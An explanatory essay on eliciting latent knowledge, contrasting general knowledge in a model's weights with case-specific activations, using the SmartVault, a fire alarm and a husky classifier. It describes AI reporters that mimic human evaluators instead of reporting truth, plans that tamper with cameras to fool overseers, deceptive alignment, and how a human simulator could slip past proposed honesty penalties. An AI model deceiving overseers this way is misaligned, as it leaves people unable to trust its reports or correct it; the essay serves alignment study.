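# Case-Specific Activations and General Knowledge in Weights as Targets for Eliciting Latent Knowledge

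## What a model stores in its weights and what it computes about one case

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI alignment problem of getting a trained model to report honestly what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out as an open problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They worried that AI systems would come to make important decisions while understanding basic facts about the consequences that the people in charge do not see. For example, someone who has to approve a plan may see a predicted outcome that looks fine, when the model that made the prediction has also computed that the plan ends badly. That person needs a way to get this information out of the model.

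"What the model knows" can mean its general knowledge or what it represents about one case. A model that has learned how cameras fail can use that knowledge on any problem. While it works through a particular plan, it may also represent that this camera is going to fail. A method that extracts the general knowledge will not necessarily extract the fact about this camera, and approval of the plan may depend on that fact.

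### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A neural network takes in text or an image as lists of numbers. It multiplies these by other numbers, adds the results, and applies a few simple functions, repeating this over many layers until it produces an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

The multipliers are the weights, also called parameters. Training adjusts them gradually, and in most systems they then stay fixed, though a few newer designs keep changing some of them during use. A model with fixed weights applies the same ones to a question about tax law and to a request for a poem. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

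Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from one input to another. In an example from 3Blue1Brown, a website of mathematics lessons, the numbers that encode the word "bank" shift towards the meaning "riverbank" when "river" and "jumped into" appear nearby.

*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) follows one fact from the weights into the activations, using the task of completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". GPT-3 represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Suppose that one direction in this space stands for the first name Michael, another for the last name Jordan and another for basketball, and that an earlier layer has already gathered both names into a single vector. The network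 multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights. One row of the matrix is the sum of the Michael and Jordan directions, so that row yields 2 when both names are present and at most 1 otherwise. The network then subtracts 1, which is also stored as a weight, and replaces any negative result with zero. This leaves 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan. The network multiplies this number, which is an activation, by the basketball direction, stored as a column of a second weight matrix, and adds the product to the original vector. The vector now encodes Michael, Jordan and basketball.

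The weights linked Michael Jordan to basketball before anyone typed the sentence, but the activations represented basketball only after his name appeared. Sanderson and Sun acknowledge that real models are less tidy than this, because a single neuron rarely represents one clean feature. More often, a feature corresponds to a combination of many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. So nobody can find the facts about Jordan by looking up his name in the weights.

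### The predictor and its two possible reporters

In the ELK setting, the model whose knowledge people want is a predictor. It takes early observations and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what a camera will show. In the standard example, the SmartVault, the camera watches a diamond. Christiano and colleagues picture a predictor that first infers the situation and then uses the result to predict the video. That result is the latent state, the predictor's internal description of one situation. Suppose a thief is going to tamper with the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts the reassuring picture that the camera will then show. The tampering must have left some trace in the latent state, or the forecast would have been wrong.

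A reporter is a component that takes the predictor's latent state and a question and returns an answer that people can understand. The obvious way to build one is to train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the latent state into human terms and answers from that. The human simulator uses the latent state only to recover what a person would have seen (the video and the list of actions), and then answers as that person would. Both give the same answers when people understand the scene, so training doesn't favour either one. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when the tampering is too good for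 a person to notice, and only the direct translator is useful in those cases.

Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They do not claim it would be the human simulator, but because they want a method that works in the worst case, this uncertainty is enough for them to reject the simple strategy.

They also don't formally define "know", but they list informal signs that a model really knew the better answer. One is that some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks the fact in question, and the model performs better because of it. Another is that the same feature is at work on this particular input, meaning that the model's output scores better in the real world than it would if the facts of the case were different. Their idea of latent knowledge therefore includes both a standing ability and its use on the case at hand.

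### A fire alarm

Christiano and colleagues make the argument concrete by assuming a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and a table of probabilities for each variable. The predictor sets the variables it has observed to their observed values and computes the probabilities of the others.

The smallest net that shows the difference between general and case-specific knowledge has two variables, fire and alarm, with an arrow from fire to alarm. Its tables hold three numbers. On any given night the probability of a fire is 1%. The alarm sounds in 90% of fires, and it also sounds on 5% of the nights without one. Tonight it sounds. Bayes' rule gives the probability that there is a fire:

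P(fire | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.15

Counting nights gives the same result. Out of 10,000 nights, 100 have a fire, and the alarm sounds on 90 of those. The other 9,900 nights have 495 false alarms. So 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%.

The tables are general knowledge that applies every night, while the 15%, which statisticians call the posterior, is about tonight. Someone who has only the tables can work out that the risk is about 15% after an alarm and about 0.1% on a quiet night, but cannot tell whether the alarm has sounded tonight. Nobody could recover the tables from the 15% alone, because other tables lead to the same figure. For example, a building with more fires and a worse alarm might have a 10% probability of fire each night and an alarm that sounds in 90% of fires and on 55% of other nights. After an alarm,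 the probability of fire there is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.495), again about 15%.

The tables and the observation together determine the posterior, just as a network's weights and input together determine its activations (leaving aside any randomness in the computation). In principle, then, the weights and the input already contain all the information in the activations. Working out the result directly is feasible with three numbers, but with billions, the practical way to find out what the weights imply about an input is to run the model on it, which produces the result in the activations.

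The comparison with a Bayes net does not extend much further. Christiano and colleagues expect real models to use a messy mixture of rules of thumb, deduction and other methods. Weights also lack the labels that come with a Bayes net's tables.

### Occurrent and dispositional belief

Philosophers made a similar distinction long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He holds this belief occurrently on the rare occasions when he thinks about it, and only dispositionally the rest of the time, just as a sleeping runner can still be someone who runs a six-minute mile. In one common view, the belief is stored in memory, Harry retrieves it when he sees a plaid tie, and the occurrent belief ends when he turns to something else.

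In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. Dispositional attitudes "would be encoded in the weights", and occurrent ones "would be encoded in neural activations". His example of a dispositional belief is that Paris is the capital of France, which he believes even when asleep. His example of an occurrent attitude is the active judgment that France has won more medals than Australia. He makes both remarks about networks in parentheses, in a passage that opens with "Roughly speaking", and he calls the paper a rough draft. The remarks are comments on the old distinction, and it would be a mistake to cite them as a finding about how networks work.

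Chalmers needs the distinction for propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system by its attitudes, such as belief or desire, to whole propositions. He argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing either an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. His long-term goal is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. The list might never end, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. As one remedy, Chalmers suggests logging only the occurrent attitudes. Such a log would suit somebody approving a plan, because it would include a judgment that the camera will fail. It would omit most of what the model knows, because the model does not use most of its knowledge on any one run.

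Picturing the weights as a warehouse can also mislead, because they may produce a regularity without any part of them encoding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess computer that nearly always brings its queen out early, although no line of its program contains that rule. The habit emerges from other instructions. Philosophers disagree about whether a pattern like this would count as a belief in a person. In a network, a search of the weights for a stored statement could find nothing even though the model reliably behaves as if the statement were there.

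### Where the two distinctions come apart

General knowledge is usually in a model's weights and case-specific knowledge in its activations, because training ended before events such as tonight's alarm. But activations also carry general facts once the model has recalled them, as with basketball above. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. As expected, the activations for the last piece of text in the final layer, just before the output, mattered most. Certain activations in a middle layer came second, and these carried a piece of general knowledge toward the output. Similarly, if someone reading activations finds "memory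 access of this kind can corrupt a camera", the model has recalled a fact about cameras, but it may or may not have concluded that this camera is corrupted.

Weights can hold very specific facts, such as one person's birthday. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built blocks of weights to store facts of their choosing. When they swapped one block for another with different facts in it, the surrounding model gave the new facts without retraining. This proof of concept shows that weights can store facts this specific, though the researchers stress that how ordinary models store facts is still unclear. A birthday is general knowledge in the sense that the model brings it to every situation. But if a decision depends on that person's age, the weights already held a fact about the case before the run began.

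The same information can go into either the weights or the activations. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made up words such as "brindlex", so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data, and gave four small language models 50 examples that defined them. In one condition, the examples stayed in the model's input, and so in its activations. In another, the researchers used the examples to update the weights and then removed the text. When asked for a fact from the examples, all four models scored 100% with the examples in the input and at most 5% after the weight updates. The one model that received 200 updates still scored under 5%.

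Niu and colleagues measured that gap after a few quick updates to small models, and did not set out to measure what long training can put into weights. Their other results also don't divide neatly into facts in activations and skills in weights. On a task where the model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract according to a rule it had just learned, the smallest Qwen model scored 26% with activations alone, 41% with updated weights alone and 64% with both.

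Researchers also use the vocabulary differently. Niu and colleagues use "parametric memory" only for weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, uses the term for both weights and stored activations, while noting that the activations usually last for one session and edits to weights for longer. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) says that text supplied as context lives in a state that the frozen model "computes afresh in every forward pass". It measures the value of both context and weights by the bits each saves the model on new queries, and considers when information should move from one to the other. Whether a piece of knowledge is general or case-specific depends on its content, not on whether it sits in weights or activations, and engineers can change where it sits.

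Researchers who try to elicit knowledge look for different things. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), a later experimental paper, looks for patterns in a network's activations that track the true state of the world. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* looks for anything a model knows but does not put into words by default, which includes both case-specific and general knowledge. When the answer decides whether an action goes ahead, it matters which knowledge the approval requires. The person on duty may be able to call the fire brigade on the 15% figure alone, or may need to see the tables as well. Reading activations requires access to the run in question, while the weights can be studied at any time, but without a particular alarm to examine. Some knowledge is also hard to attribute. If half of a conclusion comes from a note the model wrote last week and half from a document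 it has just fetched, it is unclear whose knowledge a reporter would be reporting.

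## Approving a plan in the SmartVault example

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators, designed to keep a diamond safe. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system does it for them. The system searches over many plans, each a sequence of actions. For each plan, the predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and another model, trained to imitate human judges, rates the forecast. The system then carries out a plan with a highly rated forecast.

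This arrangement rewards a good video, whether or not the diamond is safe. A plan that stops the thief gets a good rating, and so does a plan in which the thief takes the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it. People can follow simple plans themselves, but the search also finds plans that are far too complicated to follow, and they can judge those only by the video.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu first consider adding more cameras, perhaps set to watch one another. They think this is sensible but not enough, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all the cameras at once. They would also rather avoid a world in which people keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would prefer to have the evaluators ask the predictor, for every plan, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were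 true, the evaluators could reject the plans that only look good.

### What the reporter receives

The pseudocode in the appendices shows what such an answer would draw on. Its predictor is a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes a scene as a list of numbers, called the latent state z, and then generates observations from z. The predictor's weights are written θ. One function takes the early video, the actions and θ, and returns a probability distribution over z. Another takes z and θ and returns a distribution over the later video. A third infers a distribution over z from the early video, the actions and the later video, and training penalises the difference between this distribution and the one from the first function.

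The reporter is a separate function:

`reporter(question, z, θ_reporter)`

The reporter receives a question, the latent state z of one situation, and its own weights. The predictor's weights, θ, help produce z, but the reporter never receives them. Some of the training penalties that Christiano and colleagues discuss do use θ, but only to help choose a reporter.

The reporter still relies on general knowledge, which is stored in θ_reporter. Training fits the reporter to one particular predictor, and an honest reporter's weights must encode what the parts of that predictor's z represent. To determine whether there is a diamond in the room, for example, the reporter might have to check whether the 38th variable equals the 187th. If someone changed the predictor so that those variables meant something else, the same reporter would produce gibberish. But the reporter's weights need not encode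 the ways cameras fail.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of a 2022 contest, compares two worlds in which the predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal. In one world the diamond really is there, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes only in the world where it is. Since the predictor's weights and the video are the same in both worlds, the direct translator must have found the difference in z.

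A reporter that receives z may still ignore most of it. Some contestants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to z, since the human simulator's answers are not. The Alignment Research Center replied that a human simulator could use z as a random seed. It would work out which worlds a person might believe in after watching the video, then use the numbers in z to pick one. Its answers could then vary with z to any degree without conveying anything the predictor had worked out.

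### The meaning of a feature and its value today

Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that the predictor counts as knowing that the diamond is gone. Some concern the question being asked, which should be about something concrete in the world and use words that the model understands as people do. The two signs already mentioned concern the model's computation.

Researchers can only identify a feature that tracks the fact and lowers the model's loss (the error score that training reduces) by looking across many inputs. Suppose one number inside the predictor goes up whenever someone tampers with the camera, and the forecasts get worse when researchers scramble that number. These findings are a reason to label the number "tampering". Nobody could justify the label from a single run, because a high number would coincide with everything else that is true of the scene, including the weather.

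The requirement that the same feature be at work on "input x in particular" concerns a single case. Suppose that under one plan, the thief puts a picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond. The predictor correctly forecasts a video of a diamond. If the thief had taken the diamond and left the camera alone, the video would have shown an empty pedestal and the same forecast would have been badly wrong. The forecast is therefore good because of the tampering.

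Christiano and colleagues don't explicitly give these signs separate roles, but their wording supports doing so. The correlation across inputs establishes what the feature means, and the feature's value on input x gives the answer. Similarly, years of agreement between a fuel gauge's needle and the tank justify reading the needle as a measure of fuel. To know how much fuel is left, a driver needs both a marked dial and a view of where the needle is now. Whoever builds the reporter has to establish what the feature means, while the person approving a plan needs its value for that plan.

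Christiano and colleagues say that they don't know how to test for these signs in an arbitrary model, and that for now people have to use their own judgment in doubtful cases.

### A thousand plans with property X

Another of their examples lets us quantify the value of knowing a rule and of knowing an answer. A thief will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Among some range of plans, 1% stop him and another 1% tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears untouched. The diamond therefore appears safe in 2% of cases and is actually safe in half of those.

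Some of these plans have an innocuous-looking property, X. For example, they may repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations as a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned about this mechanism, so it assigns plans with X a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of a successful defence. People can notice X, but they attach no importance to it and still assign tampering a 1% chance.

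Out of 1,000 plans with X, about 500 will look safe on camera, 490 because of tampering and 10 because the SmartVault stopped the thief. This count ignores the few plans that might do both. The camera will show the theft in the other 500 plans, so nobody would approve them.

An overseer who has only the videos believes that about half of the 500 are genuine, but only 2% are. If she learns the figures and the rule that plans with X often corrupt the camera, her confidence in a safe-looking video drops from 50% to 2%. But the rule applies equally to all 500 plans, so she still cannot tell which ones are good. She can approve them all and lose the diamond 49 times out of 50, or reject them all and give up the 10 that work. An overseer who gets a true answer about each plan can approve those 10 and reject the rest without knowing about X.

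| What the overseer has | Plans approved | Diamond safe | Diamond lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video, taken at face value | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| The video and the rule about X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The video and a true answer for each plan | 10 | 10 | 0 |

This comparison assumes that the predictor can distinguish the 10 plans from the 490. If its only information were a 98% chance of tampering for each plan, an honest reporter could only repeat that figure for all 500, and an overseer who knew the rule would do just as well. There is some reason to think the predictor can do better. To forecast accurately which of the 1,000 plans will look safe, it must determine, at least roughly, whether the memory corruption reaches the camera on each plan, which is also the difference between the 490 and the 10.

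Christiano and colleagues made up these numbers for a different purpose, to catch a human simulator. A human simulator adopts the predictor's 50% chance that a plan with X will look safe, then explains the safe-looking video as a person would, splitting the probability evenly between tampering and a successful defence, at 25% each. It reports both together only 0.5% of the time, although independent events with those chances would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, and both together 0.5% of the time, which is about what independence predicts. A training penalty for the human simulator's odd negative correlation would therefore favour the direct translator. The human simulator's answer about any single plan may look reasonable, and the correlation shows up only over many plans. Christiano and colleagues don't regard the penalty as a solution, because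 a bad reporter could adjust its stories until the correlations look right.

### An exploit that nobody has a rule for

Another plan doesn't involve X. It exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people, and it relies on physics that no human understands. The overseer who knows about X checks for it, doesn't find it, sees the diamond on the video and approves the plan. If she could get a true answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", she would find out that it isn't and reject the plan, without learning anything about transistors.

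A longer list of rules would help against the exploits it covers, but only if someone applied the right rule. In another example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities, any of which a person could find by looking for vulnerabilities. The human operator of the SmartVault thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. A human observer thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, checks them and concludes that all is well. The observer could have understood number 9 but didn't think of it.

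The case for general knowledge here depends on why the predictor knows more than the overseer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why an AI system may know things that its questioner does not. The AI may have observed more, as the astronomer Johann Galle did when he pointed a telescope at Neptune in 1846. Or both may observe the same things, but the AI has a better model of the world. The paper's example of the second is a drone that streams all its laser-scanner readings to a person who can't interpret them.

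As in the drone example, the evaluators see the same early video and list of actions as the predictor, so they lack only its understanding. In principle, people who learned all of the predictor's general knowledge could work out what each plan would do, though they would have to do this for every plan. Christiano and colleagues discuss a proposal along these lines, called imitative generalization. General knowledge can only partly make up for missing observations. For example, astronomers calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Galle looked for the planet, and his observation showed that they were off by one degree.

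### Why people may not need the explanation

Christiano and colleagues argue that evaluators can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked if the predictor honestly answers that the video doesn't show what is happening in the room. Their goal, which they call narrow elicitation, is to get answers to questions that people already understand, in cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew the facts. The AI doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts. If the real cause of an event is beyond human understanding, the AI may even attribute the event to chance, as long as it doesn't offer a familiar but false explanation.

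Christiano and colleagues illustrate narrow elicitation with an AI that knows viruses cause the flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. The AI doesn't have to explain germs to them or say what it thinks of miasma. If ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like it to say that miasma was present, because the pattern the overseers attribute to miasma has a real cause. If a bioterrorist got hold of the guest list and poisoned all ten, it should say that miasma was not the cause. These answers would let the overseers tell an outbreak from an attack, even though they would still be wrong about disease. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they wouldn't treat a wrong answer about miasma as a serious failure, because the concept is too confused to support unambiguous answers.

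*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* focuses mainly on questions about how a normal-looking scene came about. The data may not be coming from the camera. The camera may be working but pointed at a moving picture, or the happy people in front of it may be actors. Any of these could produce the same video as an ordinary day, but only because someone worked to make it look right. An overseer needs to know whether the ordinary explanation is true, but doesn't need a description of what happened instead.

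Christiano and colleagues think this has a good chance of being enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. And if things are going well, it should be clear that people are alive and healthy. The argument depends on somebody asking the right question, but a broad one, such as whether the video shows what is really happening, covers many exploits that the evaluators don't know about.

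### Habits, manipulation and whole models

The argument works best for a system that predicts the consequences of its actions. In model-free reinforcement learning, a policy can learn which actions tend to earn reward without predicting their effects. Suppose that training rewarded such a policy whenever the camera showed the diamond, and that the memory access in X often made it do so. The policy might acquire a habit of accessing that location when a thief appears. On a given night, its activations might represent the thief and the chosen action but nothing about the camera. A reporter would then have no fact about the camera to translate. Someone who studied the weights might find the habit, which would at least be grounds for suspicion, but the weights might not contain the reason why the habit earned reward.

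Christiano and colleagues say that their problem statement applies almost word for word to model-free agents, and to any other system that has acquired "knowledge" that helps it achieve a low loss. A policy that acts purely from habit might not qualify. In that case, by their criteria, there would be no hidden knowledge to elicit, but the owners would still lose the diamond. One remedy is to run each proposed action through a separate predictor and elicit an answer from that predictor's latent state. This makes a case-specific answer available again, but the answer is only as good as the predictor's understanding.

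Subtle manipulation is a harder case because true answers to all the narrow questions can fail to reveal the harm. Suppose a marketer who wants the world to make as many paperclips as possible skillfully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. On the day he sees the advertisement, he has eaten, nobody has attacked him, and the camera is working properly. Narrow elicitation can't distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand from ordinary noise in the environment.

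Christiano and colleagues would deal with this kind of manipulation by comparing the viewer's future with the futures in which he saw other advertisements that seemed just as good to him beforehand, rather than by trying to make the AI report it. If he rejects the paperclip project in nearly all of them, the future in which he embraces it is suspect, even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked. The comparison still relies on answers about particular situations, but it needs a great many, mostly about situations that never occur. They say it is very unclear whether a model could give such answers.

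The comparison can also mislead. Suppose that most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, without any obvious symptom at first. Sanity would then be the unusual outcome. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a presumption in favour of the conditions that people are adapted to. The overseer needs this piece of general knowledge here, because the answers about particular futures would lead to the wrong conclusion.

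The owner of the SmartVault is approving one plan and can ask about it, but a company that releases a model needs some assurance about how it will behave on inputs that nobody has written yet. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect reward signal could produce a model that behaves well in training and catastrophically in use. One way this could happen is deceptive alignment, in which an agent earns reward during training and seeks power after deployment.

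Testing gives only limited assurance. If a model misbehaves on one in a million inputs, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of finding nothing. The activations from those tests may be no more informative, because a model handling an ordinary situation needn't represent what it would do in a different one. Its disposition to misbehave is in the weights, so the case for studying general knowledge is strongest here. An overseer could avoid the problem by questioning the model about every action after release, if the delay were acceptable and the reporter remained honest on the dangerous input. Christiano and colleagues expect ELK methods to help with deceptive alignment too, since in both problems training has to select an honest system over a dishonest one that scores equally well.

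### What feedback on answers can guarantee

So far the overseer has been getting true answers, and someone has to build the reporter that gives them. Friedl and colleagues prove that a common way of training one cannot guarantee honesty. They work with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra variables for an agent's decisions and rewards. The agent has its own model of the world, and it has observations. Its answer y to a question about some variable Y is honest if

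P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every other possible answer y′,

where P is the probability according to the agent's own model. This definition combines the two kinds of knowledge. The model of the world is general, the observations belong to the case, and the honest answer is the agent's best guess about the case given both.

A best guess can leave out too much information for an approval decision. In the fire alarm example, the probability of a fire after the alarm is 15%, so the honest answer to "Is there a fire?" would be no. If a predictor's only information about a plan were that it had property X, it would put the probability of tampering at 49%, and its honest answer to "Will anyone tamper with the camera?" would also be no. If asked whether the diamond will be safe, it would again answer no, and that answer would protect the owner. Friedl and colleagues define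 honesty for plain assertions because language models mostly produce those, and they note that a question about probabilities would need a different definition.

Their proofs add an evaluator who rewards the agent when its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is dishonest, because it gets more reward by repeating the mistakes than by telling the truth. This result assumes that the agent's answers don't affect its reward by changing the rest of the environment. That assumption fits a reporter trained on recorded videos, but it would not fit one whose answers decided which plans went ahead and whose reward depended on the results.

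The main theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. For example, an engineer might correctly label 1,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect. One agent learns to predict whether the code is correct, another learns to predict what the engineer will say, and both get perfect scores. Both are then given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first agent calls the code incorrect, while the second calls it correct because the engineer would. A training method that selects agents only by their training performance may produce either one. Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator, a broader name for the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

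The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent, but it doesn't estimate how often training would fail. Ordinary training could still produce an honest agent every time. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world using the same variables. They leave open the hard problem of what would count as an honest answer about the diamond if the predictor had nothing that corresponded to one.

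The theorem still applies to a reporter that reads activations. The SmartVault reporter receives z, but people who train it only by marking its answers can't tell the direct translator from the human simulator. A model trained to read general rules out of another model's weights would have the same problem if people marked each rule by whether it seemed true to them. It could learn to produce rules that people already find convincing. Its list would leave out the rule describing the transistor exploit, because nobody would have recognised that rule as correct.

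To get a guarantee, developers need a way to favour the honest reporter that doesn't rely on the answers alone. Christiano and colleagues had reached this view informally in 2021 and tried several candidates, including a penalty on computation time. A human simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole train of thought to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator might look the answer up in z. But if the predictor is large enough, finding and translating the relevant parts of z could take longer than imitating a person, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

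Inspecting the networks might provide another such signal, though Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work. Developers could check, for instance, whether a reporter's answer about the diamond depends on the part of z that represents the diamond or only on the part that represents the video. They would first have to find those parts, whose locations might change. The Alignment Research Center describes a possible predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in its own internal language. It might store the claim about the camera in different places, depending on what else it detected and in what order, so developers using a check designed for one plan might look in the wrong place on the next.

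## Teaching overseers what a model has learned, with the husky classifier

The owner of the SmartVault could make good decisions from true answers about each plan, without understanding how the plans worked. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, however, Beth Barnes (2021) argues that to supervise a model that knows more about the world than people do, an overseer must be able to learn or look up everything the model knows. Otherwise the model could easily suggest plans that look good to the overseer but have serious consequences that only the model understands.

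Barnes starts from the same problem as ELK, that a model trained on questions people can answer may become a human simulator. Her remedy is to improve what people know, because their answers would be worth imitating if they had absorbed everything in the model's training data. She describes a method called imitative generalization, which is meant to approximate those answers. Paul Christiano devised it, and Barnes calls it more a research proposal than an algorithm.

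### Choosing a guide to dog breeds

In Barnes's example, the task is to sort photos of dogs by breed. One set of photos has labels and another doesn't. The people who will label photos are familiar with dogs but can't tell all the breeds apart. Every husky in the labelled set stands on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled set stand on grass.

A network trained on the labelled photos might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photo with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the photos equally well, and the network's design probably doesn't favour the first. But people who had never heard of huskies would find the first rule much easier to believe, because they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog rather than the ground.

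Imitative generalization uses this expectation to choose a guide, G, which in the simplest version is a text describing each breed. People judge a candidate guide in two ways. They say how plausible it is in itself, and they say how likely each label is to be right for its photo if everything in the guide is true. The search looks for the guide with the highest value of

log P(G) + Σ log P(y | x, G),

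where P is the probability that people assign, x is a photo, y is its label, and the sum runs over all the labelled photos. The first term is the log prior and the sum is the log likelihood. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so by Bayes' rule the winner is the guide that people would consider most probable if they could take in all the labelled photos. The fire alarm calculation applied the same rule to a single night.

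As a made-up example of how the two terms work together, suppose there are 1,000 labelled photos, 50 of them of huskies, and people with a good guide give each correct label a probability of 90%. Suppose they also give the wolf-like description a prior probability of 1% and the rule about white pixels a prior probability of one in a million.

| What the guide says about huskies | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
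|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy and wolf-like | −4.6 | −105.4 | −110.0 |
| Any photo with a white lower half | −13.8 | −105.4 | −119.2 |
| Small and short-haired | −4.6 | −215.2 | −219.8 |

The first two guides fit the photos equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. The third sounds as plausible as the first, but people who trust it assign the correct label only a 10% probability on each of the 50 husky photos, which rules it out.

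The search considers too many guides for people to judge them all, so two models learn to imitate the two kinds of judgment. Barnes would make judging easier by asking people which of two guides is more plausible, instead of asking for a number. As the search reaches new guides, people judge some of them too, and the developers retrain both models on those judgments.

People then use the winning guide to label a sample of the new photos. Someone who sees a husky on grass reads the description and says it is probably a husky. Another model learns to imitate these answers and labels the remaining photos. People handled the change from snow to grass when they labeled the sample. Since the sample comes from the same set as the rest, this model doesn't have to label an unfamiliar kind of photo.

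### What the guide leaves to its user

The guide is general knowledge. The search selects it before anyone labels the new photos, and everyone uses the same guide for every photo. It contains nothing about any particular photo, such as whether this dog has a fluffy coat. The person labeling the photo has to see that for herself, so she still wouldn't know the breed from a badly blurred photo, even with a perfect guide.

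The final model therefore reports what a person with the guide would conclude. Nobody has to train a predictor or read its activations. In the SmartVault, the guide might explain how memory accesses corrupt the camera and how the transistor exploit works. An overseer would still have to apply the guide to every plan herself, or have a model imitate someone who did.

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020), the original proposal, uses forecasting as its example. The labelled data are past questions whose outcomes are known, and the new data are questions about the coming years. The guide is a few pages of trend models, background assumptions and estimates. The data may contain billions of examples, but a person considers only one at a time, and the search learns from all of them.

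Christiano pointed out that a few pages would not make anyone as good as a forecaster who had practised on the data for years. He suggested letting the guide grow into a library. Two AI systems would debate what the library implied about a question, quoting short passages to a person who had read almost none of it. This makes the guide more powerful, but the person depends on the debate to bring up the relevant passages.

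### A guide made of neurons

Even a library may be the wrong form. Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score and adjusts all the weights together. Text can't be improved this way because words can't change by small amounts. Barnes thinks the more serious problem is that some knowledge may be inefficient to put into words. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, Christiano gave the example of an image classifier that has learned to associate a certain kind of curve with books. Describing the curve in words would take far more space than the network needs to represent it. He thought the method would fail if the guide had to be text.

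Barnes's alternative is a neural network with written annotations. These might describe neuron 327 as indicating a dog's ears and the final neuron as indicating a husky. The search adjusts the weights and annotations together, using the same two terms as before. To compare this network with a text guide, she imagines a blind person who has to label the photos. A text would have to take the person through each image pixel by pixel, with calculations for finding edges. The person could instead run the photo through an annotated network and learn that the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat were active.

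The notes could be wrong, since a snow detector called "husky" would do just as well on the labelled photos. Catching the mistake therefore depends on the human prior. Someone who saw that snow alone could activate the "husky" neuron would find the notes implausible and rate them lower.

In this version, the guide is still general knowledge, because its weights and notes are the same for every photo. But the blind person relies on the activations from running it on a particular photo to find out what that dog looks like. The notes explain what each feature means, and the activations give its value for that photo, as with the feature for tampering in the SmartVault. A proposal for teaching people general knowledge now depends on reading activations, although they belong to a network that the search optimized to be readable.

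Christiano has moved in the same direction, writing in a later comment on *Learning the prior* that a competitive guide would probably have to look a lot like a network's weights, and that this might only restate the original problem.

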